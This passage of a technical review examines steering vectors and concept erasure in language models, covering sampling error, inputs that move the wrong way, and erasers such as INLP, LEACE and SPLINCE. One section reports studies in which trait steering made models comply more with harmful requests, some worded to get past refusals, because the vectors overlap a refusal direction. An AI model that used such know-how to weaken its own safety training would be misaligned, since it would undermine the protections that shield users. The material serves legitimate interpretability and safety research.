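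Sampling error is probably more harmful than a random direction, because it falls mostly along the directions in which texts vary. If the activations vary in only 50 directions, as in the earlier example, the typical component along each is 1/√50. The error in the honesty example would then change the length coordinate by about 0.21 units, or 3.5 tokens.

Large pushes in random directions can also affect a model's answers. Scherbakov and colleagues tested three random directions on harmful requests modified to get past a model's refusals. In Qwen3-8B, random pushes half as long as the activation lowered the average harmfulness score of the answers from 0.527 to 0.377, while directions chosen for their relevance to safety lowered it to 0.079. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the random directions made almost no difference.

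Ong and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two terms in the formula, so the side effects they measured don't by themselves show an error in the vectors. A single axis, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, explained about 64% of the variance in the effects, while the largest axis in unsteered answers explained at most 10%. A shared confound is one possible cause, because prompts that call for initiative or thorough explanation may also call for fuller answers. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so it can't be the whole explanation.

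Comparing steering vectors with each other predicts side effects poorly. The cosine between two vectors explained at most 23% of the variance. One reason is that cosine is symmetric, while the effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is $g_j\cdot v_i$ and the reverse effect is $g_i\cdot v_j$. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

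Ong and colleagues got better predictions by estimating how steering at one layer would change a later layer, then applying a probe for each behaviour to the result. Both steps used only unsteered text. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

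A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues first described this problem in detail in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). For Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, they fitted difference-in-means vectors on 40 datasets, mostly two-option questions about a model's personality and attitudes. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on each test question and recorded the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They define steerability as the slope of this difference against steering strength.

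Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and each dataset had some inputs for which it was negative. In several datasets, steering shifted the response the wrong way for almost half of the inputs. Some of these datasets had two separate clusters of inputs, one responding as intended and the other in the opposite direction.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The questions labelled their options "(A)" and "(B)", and in some datasets the options were "Yes" and "No". Steering worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter or word, which varied by dataset, such as B for one about corrigibility and A for one about self-awareness.

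A simple model shows how such a bias could turn nearly half of the inputs the wrong way. Suppose a vector raises the desired answer by *s* and also raises A relative to B by *c*. The steerability is then

$$s + c \;\text{ if the desired answer is A}, \qquad s - c \;\text{ if it is B}.$$

With *s* = 1 and *c* = 1.5, the two values are 2.5 and −0.5. Every question whose desired answer is B moves the wrong way, even though the average is still 1, which looks like success.

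This bias remained even though Tan and colleagues had assigned the desired answer equally often to each letter and word. Balancing cancels the letter's contribution only if the letter affects the activations equally in both arrangements, and it doesn't control how later layers respond to the vector. They did not establish whether the bias came from incomplete cancellation or from the later layers. In some datasets, the answer format explained a large part of the variation between inputs, but in others most of the variation was unexplained.

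They also tested the vectors under new prompts, including instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts usually stayed easy to steer (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). But vectors tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This is a problem because developers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

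These results concern the choice between two short answers. An input with a slightly negative slope counts as moving the wrong way, even if steering would never change the model's answer. The share of inputs that move the wrong way therefore overstates how often a user would notice steering backfire.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar failure rate with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share varied from 3% to 50% across datasets.

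They also fitted vectors from seven types of prompt. Some prompts contained the answer, while others stopped just before it. Some added instructions or five worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For the same dataset, cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error can't explain the low values, because redrawing 200 to 500 examples of a single prompt type gave cosines above 0.99. Yet every prompt type shifted answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly better than the others.

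One explanation is that the vectors share the same target component and differ in their errors. If the errors are unrelated, the cosine between two vectors at the same angle θ to the target is cos² θ. A cosine of 0.07 would then mean that each vector is 75° from the target and that its unintended component is 3.6 times as large as its intended one. The vectors could still work equally well, because Braun and colleagues added them at full length, so a large error would not have reduced the amount added along the target.

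Alternatively, the vectors may raise the desired answer through different features. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it measured only the preference between two answers. Seven vectors with similar effects on that preference could have very different effects on everything else the model writes.

Steering worked better on datasets where the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and fewer inputs moved the wrong way. Fewer inputs also moved the wrong way on datasets where the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector. Braun's thesis concludes that steering fails when a single direction is too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour.

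That may be true of some behaviours, but the answer letters could produce the same pattern even if the representation is linear. When prompts already contain the answer, each pair's difference includes both the concept and the gap between "A" and "B", and the gap's sign depends on which letter is the desired answer. If the letter gap is perpendicular to the concept's difference and twice as long, each pair's difference has a cosine of 0.45 with the concept direction, even though that direction is the same in every pair. Any part of the letter gap that remains after averaging would make steering work worse on one half of the questions than on the other. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't identify the cause.

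### Variation between models

Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models they tested, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are limited evidence for this, and Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found much more variation with other steering methods.

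They tested three methods, none of which adds a concept's difference in means:

- DoLa changes the model's next-token probabilities by contrasting its final layer with an earlier one. It doesn't use a concept direction at all.
- Function vectors, described earlier, sum the average outputs of selected attention heads and add the result to an activation.
- Task vectors replace an entire activation with one recorded from a prompt that contains worked examples.

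They tested DoLa on 10 models and the two vector methods on up to 36, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. On a truthfulness test, DoLa raised the original 7-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 26% to 32%, but most other models gained nothing, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

For the vector methods, the goal was to match the accuracy that a model achieves with five worked examples in its prompt, but without giving it any. The 11 tasks included antonyms, capital cities and translation. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy:

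| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search for the best settings varied the strength of the function vector and the number of heads in it, so some of the default failures came from the wrong strength or too few heads. These figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues report the best result from the search. Even so, nearly a quarter of the combinations failed to recover half of the five-example accuracy.

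The results show that success on a few models is weak evidence of success on others, but they don't show how often difference-in-means concept vectors fail. Ong and colleagues did use the difference in means, and only 47 to 52 of their 67 behaviours, depending on the model, passed a test of whether steering reliably changed the behaviour in the intended direction.

### Effects on refusal

Steering's side effects matter most when they affect a model's safety training. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models towards traits with no explicit connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, some of them worded to make refusal less likely. Steering raised compliance by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending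 on the trait and the model.

They traced these changes to overlap with a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. In five of the six models, the correlation between a vector's cosine to this direction and its effect on compliance was between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made these models more compliant. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no clear relationship. Its p-value implies a sample of about nine vectors, so even the strong correlations are based on few data points.

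Removing the overlap had a much smaller effect than these correlations suggest. When Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average change in compliance shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers restore the removed component. In either case, overlap with this one direction is more useful for identifying which vectors have the largest effects than for explaining those effects.

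Ong and colleagues found that overlap with a refusal direction doesn't reliably identify the vectors that affect refusal either. For 26 vectors in Gemma 3 4B, the correlation between the cosine to a refusal direction and the measured effect on refusal was only 0.01 to 0.24, depending on the layers and measurements used. The two studies used different models, traits and requests, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a low cosine to a refusal direction doesn't show that a vector is safe.

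Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better direction to remove. They trained it to restore refusals of harmful requests while preserving the vector's intended effect and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The average rates of compliance with harmful requests, over vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, were:

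| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The intended effect largely survived, so most of the harm came from a part of the vector that wasn't needed for it. This is consistent with a vector made up of a target plus an error, but the removed part isn't necessarily an estimation error. The training objective rewarded refusing more often than the unsteered model does, and compliance in both Qwen models ended below the unsteered rate. The removed direction could also belong to the trait in a way that the trait scores didn't measure. For example, a vector for openness might make a model more willing to answer any request, even if the vector were estimated perfectly.

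### Success on 1,035 concept pairs

Scherbakov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that difference-in-means steering works, reporting that their vectors steered almost all of 1,035 concept pairs. For each pair, they wrote 24 prompts on a related theme that favoured neither concept, and they steered three models in both directions. A language model rated the outputs for concept expression, relevance to the prompt and fluency. They combined these ratings into the same 0–2 harmonic mean that Wu and colleagues used to compare fitting methods.

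At the best layer and strength for each model, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B. The difference in means scored only 0.239 in Wu and colleagues' study. Better vectors may account for some of the gap. With 1,000 matched stories per side and an *r* of about 2.8, sampling error adds an unintended push only 5% as large as the intended one. The prompts probably account for some of the gap too, because a prompt about a concept's theme makes the concept easy to express. Even an unsteered answer to such a prompt can express the concept, so the gain over unsteered answers measures the vector's effect better. In Llama and Gemma, this gain kept increasing up to the highest strength tested.

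These results conflict less with those of Tan and colleagues than they first appear to, because a high average is compatible with many individual failures. An average of 1.2 could mean that every answer scored 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, or that 60% of the answers were perfect and the rest scored zero.

The score does detect some side effects, because the fluency score penalises repetitive answers and the relevance score penalises those that drift off topic. At the highest strength, 47% of Qwen's answers were highly repetitive when Scherbakov and colleagues steered it towards the second concept in each pair, compared with 17% when they steered it towards the first.

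But none of the three questions covers changes in other traits. In one example, a user asks for help understanding a new office policy, and Llama, steered towards terseness, replies, "I can't help with that." The answer is fluent and terse. A judge might deduct points for relevance, but the score would not show that steering had turned a helpful answer into a refusal. In another example, Llama, steered towards calm, says it is "excited to share" its view of the future, which sounds more like optimism than calm.

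The judge's scores also don't show whether the vector represents the named concept or a close neighbour. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the one for empathy against indifference. Steering one unit along the warmth direction therefore also moves the activations 0.94 units along the empathy direction, and steering with the empathy vector would probably score almost as well for warmth.

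Many of the vectors also share a broad component that runs from bad to good. In Llama, the vector for earning versus breaking trust has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with this component. A vector that made every answer more positive could score well on dozens of pairs. Scoring each steered answer on all the other concepts, as Ong and colleagues did with their 67 behaviours, would show how much of each vector's effect is specific to the concept it is named after.

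## Erasing a concept along a wrong direction

When a steering vector is misaligned, the analyst can increase its strength to restore the intended effect on the concept, but this causes side effects. Erasure has no comparable setting. If the estimated direction is wrong, erasure leaves part of the concept in place and removes part of every feature that overlaps the estimate.

### What a wrong projection leaves behind

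As before, let the unit estimate *v* make an angle θ with the target direction *t*, and let *e* be the perpendicular unit vector along which the error points. Deleting *v* turns one unit of the concept into

$$t-(v\cdot t)\,v \;=\; \sin^2\theta\; t-\sin\theta\cos\theta\; e.$$

This remainder has length sin θ, so a fraction sin²θ of the concept's variance remains. For a difference in means without confounds, the earlier formula for the cosine gives a fraction of about *r*/(*n* + *r*), where *r* is the noise-to-signal ratio and *n* is the number of examples per side.

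The table uses *r* = 10.6, the value fitted to the story data. The last column gives the AUROC of the best new probe after the erasure in the earlier made-up model whose activations vary equally in 50 directions. Before the erasure, the best linear probe in that model has an AUROC of 0.985.

| Stories per side | Angle to the target | Concept's variance left | AUROC of the best new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
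| 8 | 49° | 57% | 0.95 |
| 32 | 30° | 25% | 0.86 |
| 128 | 16° | 8% | 0.73 |
| 500 | 8° | 2% | 0.62 |

With 8 stories per side, the erasure would hardly affect a new probe. An analyst who checked only the deleted direction would miss this, because every activation would score exactly zero along it.

If the contrast set has a confound, a new probe trained on the same examples can miss the failure too. The unit vector for honesty confounded with length is $0.8\,w_{\text{honesty}} - 0.6\,w_{\text{length}}$. Deleting it gives honest answers and lies in the contrast set the same average activation, so a new probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But the deletion also turns one unit of honesty into $0.36\,w_{\text{honesty}} + 0.48\,w_{\text{length}}$. If the activations scatter equally in all directions, the AUROC on honest answers and lies of the same length falls only from 0.92 to 0.80. Some of the honesty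 signal is now in the length coordinate, so that coordinate is higher for an honest answer than for a lie with the same number of tokens.

Erasing *v* also removes a fraction *c*² of the squared length of any other feature whose direction has cosine *c* with *v*. Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B have a cosine of 0.94, so erasing the warmth vector would leave only 12% of the empathy vector's squared length. A perfect estimate of warmth would not prevent this if the two target directions are that close.

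A probe can still easily detect a concept from a small remainder, because its accuracy depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows this with an edit that shrinks some directions without deleting them. The edit multiplies each centred activation by an invertible matrix *A*. For any probe with weights *w* on the original activations, a probe with weights $(A^\top)^{-1}w$ and a suitable offset gives the same scores on the edited ones. Averaged over three language models and seven targets, newly fitted probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 and an AUROC of 0.928 both before and after the edit.

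A projection isn't invertible, but it can preserve the concept almost as well as an invertible map does. If the activations barely vary along *e*, deleting *v* shrinks the concept's signal and the noise around it by the same factor, so a new probe can detect the concept almost as well as before. Erasure can therefore do worse than the AUROCs in the table show.

### Deleting one probe after another

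A linear probe's weights are a poor direction to delete, even with unlimited training data, because they form a filter rather than a pattern. The 150 probes described earlier had low cosines with the difference in means, so deleting a typical probe's direction would leave 91% of the squared distance between the two groups' averages in Llama and 95% in Qwen.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain the problem for maximum-margin probes, whose direction depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Deleting that direction guarantees that no linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly. But the other examples may still lie mostly on opposite sides of a different boundary, so a new probe can separate them fairly accurately.

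Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, respond by repeating the projection. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and project out its direction as well.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

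Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so for a concept with two values, every round removes one more dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on the vectors of the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still recovered the gender association with 85.0% accuracy. The researchers expected this, since INLP is designed only to stop linear classifiers.

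Many rounds don't always suffice even for that. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) ran 32 rounds of INLP to remove information about whether a model's answer was correct, but the AUROC was still 0.58 to 0.75 across five language models. RLACE, which directly searches for a projection that defeats linear classifiers, reduced it to 0.48–0.51 on the same models.

### Damage to a classifier that ignores the concept

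Each additional projection also does further damage to other features. Kumar and colleagues showed that a maximum-margin probe tends to tilt towards features that aren't needed for classification, and they trace this tilt through INLP in Theorem 3.2.

In the four made-up biographies, the horizontal coordinate was gender and the vertical one was profession, and the gender probe pointed 27° towards the nurses. Suppose a separate classifier predicts profession from the vertical coordinate alone, with nurses above zero and surgeons below. This classifier ignores gender completely. One round of INLP moves the biographies like this:

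| Biography | Before | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−3, 0.5) | (−0.8, 1.6) |
| Female surgeon | (3, −0.5) | (0.8, −1.6) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −0.5) | (0, 0) |

The classifier can no longer tell the female nurse from the male surgeon. The new vertical coordinate is 0.8 times the old one minus 0.4 times the gender coordinate, so the classifier's output now depends on gender. The four points lie on a single line, with the female surgeon at one end and the male nurse at the other. A second gender probe would use the direction of that line, and deleting that direction would move all four biographies to (0, 0). Deleting the horizontal axis, which is also the direction of the difference in means, would have removed gender in one step and left the professions perfectly separated.

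The theorem makes the same points in general, under the assumptions of the earlier lemma:

- **Mixing.** If the probe gives weight to both the concept and other features, the first projection mixes them. Later rounds can't undo this, because a projection is not invertible.
- **Removal of the wrong feature.** If the probe gives weight only to other features, the first projection damages those and leaves the concept untouched.
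- **Collapse.** Every further round shortens the activations, as long as the new probe finds a direction that they still contain. Enough rounds can reduce them all to zero.

To test these predictions, Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier on examples with a single value of the concept, so that it couldn't learn to use the concept, and then froze it. They fitted INLP on data containing both values and varied how often the concept label matched the task label, from 50% of examples (no correlation) upwards. If the erasure were harmless, the frozen classifier's accuracy would stay the same.

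The MultiNLI task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". INLP eventually drove accuracy to chance at every level of correlation above 50%. On two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. These 2022 results come from RoBERTa, which is very small by current standards, but the geometry does not depend on the size of the model.

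Stopping early avoids the collapse but not the mixing. On synthetic sentences, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length, so the researchers could change the length directly and observe the effect on the prediction. With 80% agreement between the labels, the classifier's accuracy first dropped after several rounds. By then, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. A developer who stopped at that point, as a common rule recommends, would have made the classifier more dependent on the concept. (This experiment used sums of word vectors rather than RoBERTa.)

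### Why removal tests give wrong answers

Damage to other features also undermines erasure as a test of what a model relies on. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers remove a concept with INLP and, if the model's performance drops, conclude that the model used the concept. This conclusion would be wrong for Kumar and colleagues' frozen classifiers, which never used the concept but lose accuracy because the erasure damages the features they did use.

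The opposite error is also possible. If erasing a wrong direction leaves 57% of the concept's variance in place, a model that relies on the concept may behave much as before, and the analyst may conclude that the concept doesn't affect the model's behavior.

The choice of eraser can change where in a model a concept seems to matter. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) repeated an amnesic probing experiment that removes part-of-speech information from BERT, one layer at a time. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, yet a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. INLP damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6. Their own eraser removed only 17 dimensions, had little effect up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

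### LEACE and linear guardedness

Belrose and colleagues count erasure as successful if the activations *linearly guard* the concept, meaning that no linear predictor $w\cdot h+b$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. They prove that this is true exactly when every class has the same average activation.

The proof for two classes uses the fact that, with a convex loss and a linear predictor, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average activation. If both classes have the same average, the predictor therefore does no better than a constant predictor that always gives its output at that average. Conversely, at the best constant predictor under the logistic loss, where *w* is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to *w* is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. If the averages differ, a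 small step against the gradient reduces the loss, so some linear predictor beats the best constant.

This result makes the difference in means δ the direction to delete, rather than a probe's weights, and a single deletion is enough. But there are many ways to delete it. Let μ be the overall average activation and consider

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h-\delta\;q\cdot(h-\mu), \qquad q\cdot\delta=1.$$

Any such *q* makes the two class averages coincide. The average squared change to the activations is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,q^\top\Sigma q$, where Σ is now the covariance of all activations together. Choosing *q* to minimise this change gives LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure:

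$$h \;\rightarrow\; h-\delta\;\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

LEACE thus measures the concept with the filter, Σ⁻¹δ, and subtracts along the pattern, δ. In the two-dimensional example with a distractor at 45°, the difference in means was horizontal. Setting every horizontal coordinate to the mean would change the activations by a mean squared distance of 0.85. LEACE sets each horizontal coordinate to the value predicted from the vertical one, which preserves the distractor and reduces the change to about half that, 0.43.

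Smaller edits do less damage. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. In the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, deleting random directions left the prediction loss at 0.69 bits per byte. Erasing parts of speech with LEACE raised it to 1.73, and an older method, which gives the same guarantee but doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. More than half of the increase under the older method therefore probably reflects damage to other information rather than the importance of parts of speech.

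LEACE avoids INLP's tilted probes and endless rounds, but its guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, and sampling error in δ leaves a remainder on new data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the activations are rescaled to vary equally in all directions, the squared length of this remainder is proportional to *d*/*n*, the number of dimensions over the number of examples. It does not depend on the strength of the concept. This result agrees with the earlier error formula, in which tr(Σ) becomes *d* after the rescaling.

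The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. In a study by He and colleagues, LEACE was applied to attributes of celebrity photographs, such as smiling, using four image models. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered an erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Blocking every possible reader is far harder. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that an edit that does this can keep at most $H(X\mid A)$ bits of information about the original activation *X*. Here $H(X\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once the concept *A* is known. The proof assumes a finite set of possible activations, and an edit cannot always keep that much.

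### When the concept is associated with the task

Even with unlimited data and purely linear readers, LEACE would still fail to distinguish the concept from anything correlated with it, so it would treat correlated task information as part of the concept.

Suppose a classifier has to predict a task label, and a fraction *q* of the examples are positive for the task. He and colleagues split the covariance between the activations and the concept into three terms:

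$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,z)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

Here $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the covariances within the negative and positive task classes, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the shares of examples with the concept in each class, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the classes' average activations. LEACE deletes the direction given by the sum. The last term in that sum lies along the task's own direction, and it disappears only if the concept is equally common in both classes or the classes have the same average activation.

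Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies and measured how much a profession classifier's accuracy differed between men and women within each profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased activations. The refitted classifier was probably using gender information that remained within professions. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned in 2020 that gender can be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable within a single profession, such as nursing.

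He et al. proved in November 2026 that if the task and the concept are associated, activations can't linearly guard the concept both overall and within each task class without losing their linear information about the task.

To see why, suppose that within each task class, a linear score for the task has the same average with and without the concept. Let that average be *m* in the negative class and *m* + *d* in the positive class. If a share $\pi_1$ of the examples with the concept are positive for the task, and a share $\pi_0$ of those without it, the average score is $m+\pi_1 d$ with the concept and $m+\pi_0 d$ without it. Guarding the concept overall requires the difference, $(\pi_1-\pi_0)\,d$, to be zero. Either $\pi_1=\pi_0$, so the task and the concept are not associated, or $d=0$, so the average score is the same in both task classes.

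He and colleagues argue that the eraser should protect the concept within task classes instead. Their variant, TC-LEACE, deletes the directions $c_0$ and $c_1$ and leaves the task term alone. They compared it with LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. The association was strong, since 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The AUROCs for activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, were:

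| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear classifier or neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

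LEACE harmed the linear probe most on images with both a tube and a collapsed lung. The probe's AUROC for distinguishing these images from those with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614, while its AUROC for collapsed lungs without a tube fell from 0.886 to 0.808. LEACE had to lower the scores of images with a tube to cancel the association.

The LEACE version would have passed two common checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, by construction. On new images, the best classifier without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone achieves. The activations still revealed treatment among patients with the same diagnosis, but an auditor could easily have concluded from these checks that they revealed nothing more than the diagnosis.

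The conflict that He and colleagues proved accounts for only a little of this leak. Most of the leak could be recovered only with a neural network, which neither eraser is claimed to stop, and some of the rest was sampling error. When they fitted LEACE on the same images they released, so that its guarantee was exact, a linear classifier reached only 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 for TC-LEACE. The main practical benefit of TC-LEACE is that it avoids the loss in task performance.

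That benefit depends on a strong association. On 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs, the best classifiers for the concept within task classes still averaged 0.86 to 0.90 after LEACE. For the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE recovered about 0.02 of the AUROC that the linear task probe had lost. For the third with the weakest association, it did very slightly worse than LEACE. The average gain over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

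TC-LEACE has other drawbacks. By design, it lacks the overall guarantee, which can make the concept easier to infer from the activations alone. On the chest X-rays, the best classifier without access to the diagnosis detected a tube with an AUROC of 0.857 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.804 after LEACE. TC-LEACE also needs examples of every combination of the two labels. Only about 100 fitting images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions.

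A perfect nonlinear eraser would face the same conflict. He and colleagues prove that if the erased activations are independent of the concept but still carry information about an associated task, they must carry information about the concept within at least one task class. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore reports linear probes fitted separately within each task class and a nonlinear probe, in addition to an ordinary linear probe.

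### Erasers that protect the task directly

Another reply keeps the overall guarantee and adds protection for the task. SPLINCE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, looks for the smallest edit *P* that satisfies two conditions:

$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,z)=0, \qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,y)=\mathrm{Cov}(h,y),$$

where *z* is the concept and *y* is the task label. The first condition is the one that LEACE satisfies, and the second keeps the linear relationship between the activations and the task.

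They tried it on the last layer of three Llama models, with sentences about professions. The aim was to remove gender stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep gender that is part of a word's meaning (a waitress is a woman). Without erasure, a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0. LEACE reduced this factor to between 0.85 and 0.88, and SPLINCE to between 0.79 and 0.82, where 1 means no effect. The corresponding factors for factual gender were:

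| Model | No erasure | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE retained more factual gender information than LEACE in every model, but in both Llama 2 models it made the effect of that information more than 50% stronger than in the original model. Preserving a covariance therefore does not always preserve the model's behaviour. The second condition also forces larger changes to the activations than LEACE makes, and the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

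SPLINCE makes no difference if the developer refits the last layer without regularisation. Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections which delete the same directions then lead to identical predictions, because an invertible linear map connects one set of projected activations to the other. On the chest X-rays, the results of SPLINCE and LEACE for refitted linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE is useful when the later layers are frozen, as they usually are in a language model. It is still subject to the conflict between the two kinds of guardedness, since it preserves the linear task signal by design.

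An earlier method, joint subspace estimation, does not offer the guarantee but tries to find the correct concept direction. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) fit one probe for the concept and one for the task at the same time, forcing their directions to be perpendicular. They project out the task direction and refit both probes until no task direction remains, then accept a concept direction, delete it and start again. A direction counts as part of the concept only if it predicts the concept better than chance and better than it predicts the task. The second condition is meant to prevent the deletion of task directions that correlate with the concept, which INLP tends to delete.

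They repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with BERT on MultiNLI, using two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence as the concept. Joint subspace estimation was the only method that didn't reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained without the concept. INLP, RLACE and LEACE all reduced accuracy more as the correlation between the concept and the label increased.

The method relies on the concept and the task having perpendicular directions, or at least on finding perpendicular parts that predict each label well. It also needs task labels, and Holstege and colleagues suspect it becomes more sensitive to sampling error as the correlation increases. In their main test on text, which measured accuracy on data without the correlation, it was only about as good as LEACE and RLACE. They suggest BERT's training had made the task and the concept overlap.

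### Features that share a direction

If two features really do overlap in a model, a better estimate can't separate them for free. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, worked out the price in September 2026. Let *u* and *v* be the unit directions of two features, with cosine ρ, and suppose a linear edit *P* preserves the first and deletes the second, so that *Pu* = *u* and *Pv* = 0. The vector *u* − ρ*v* has length $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, and the edit turns it into *u*, which has length 1. So the edit must amplify some activations by a factor of at least

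$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

At a cosine of 0.5, the factor is 1.15. For warmth and empathy, whose cosine is 0.94, the factor is 2.9, so any noise along the amplified direction also becomes 2.9 times as large. At a cosine of 1 or −1, no linear edit can delete one direction and keep the other. SPLINCE imposes the same two conditions, keeping the task covariance direction and deleting the concept covariance direction. This is one reason to expect large distortions when those two directions nearly coincide.

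Samanta and colleagues studied the extreme case in small networks that compress 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstruct them. They fixed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. Erasing B with LEACE reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, as intended, but raised the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044. LEACE still met its guarantee, which does not cover A.

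The networks also sometimes learned nearly opposite directions for A and B when none were imposed. This happened in 13 of 240 runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when the training data made them least likely to occur together. These networks are far smaller than any language model, so the frequencies may not carry over.

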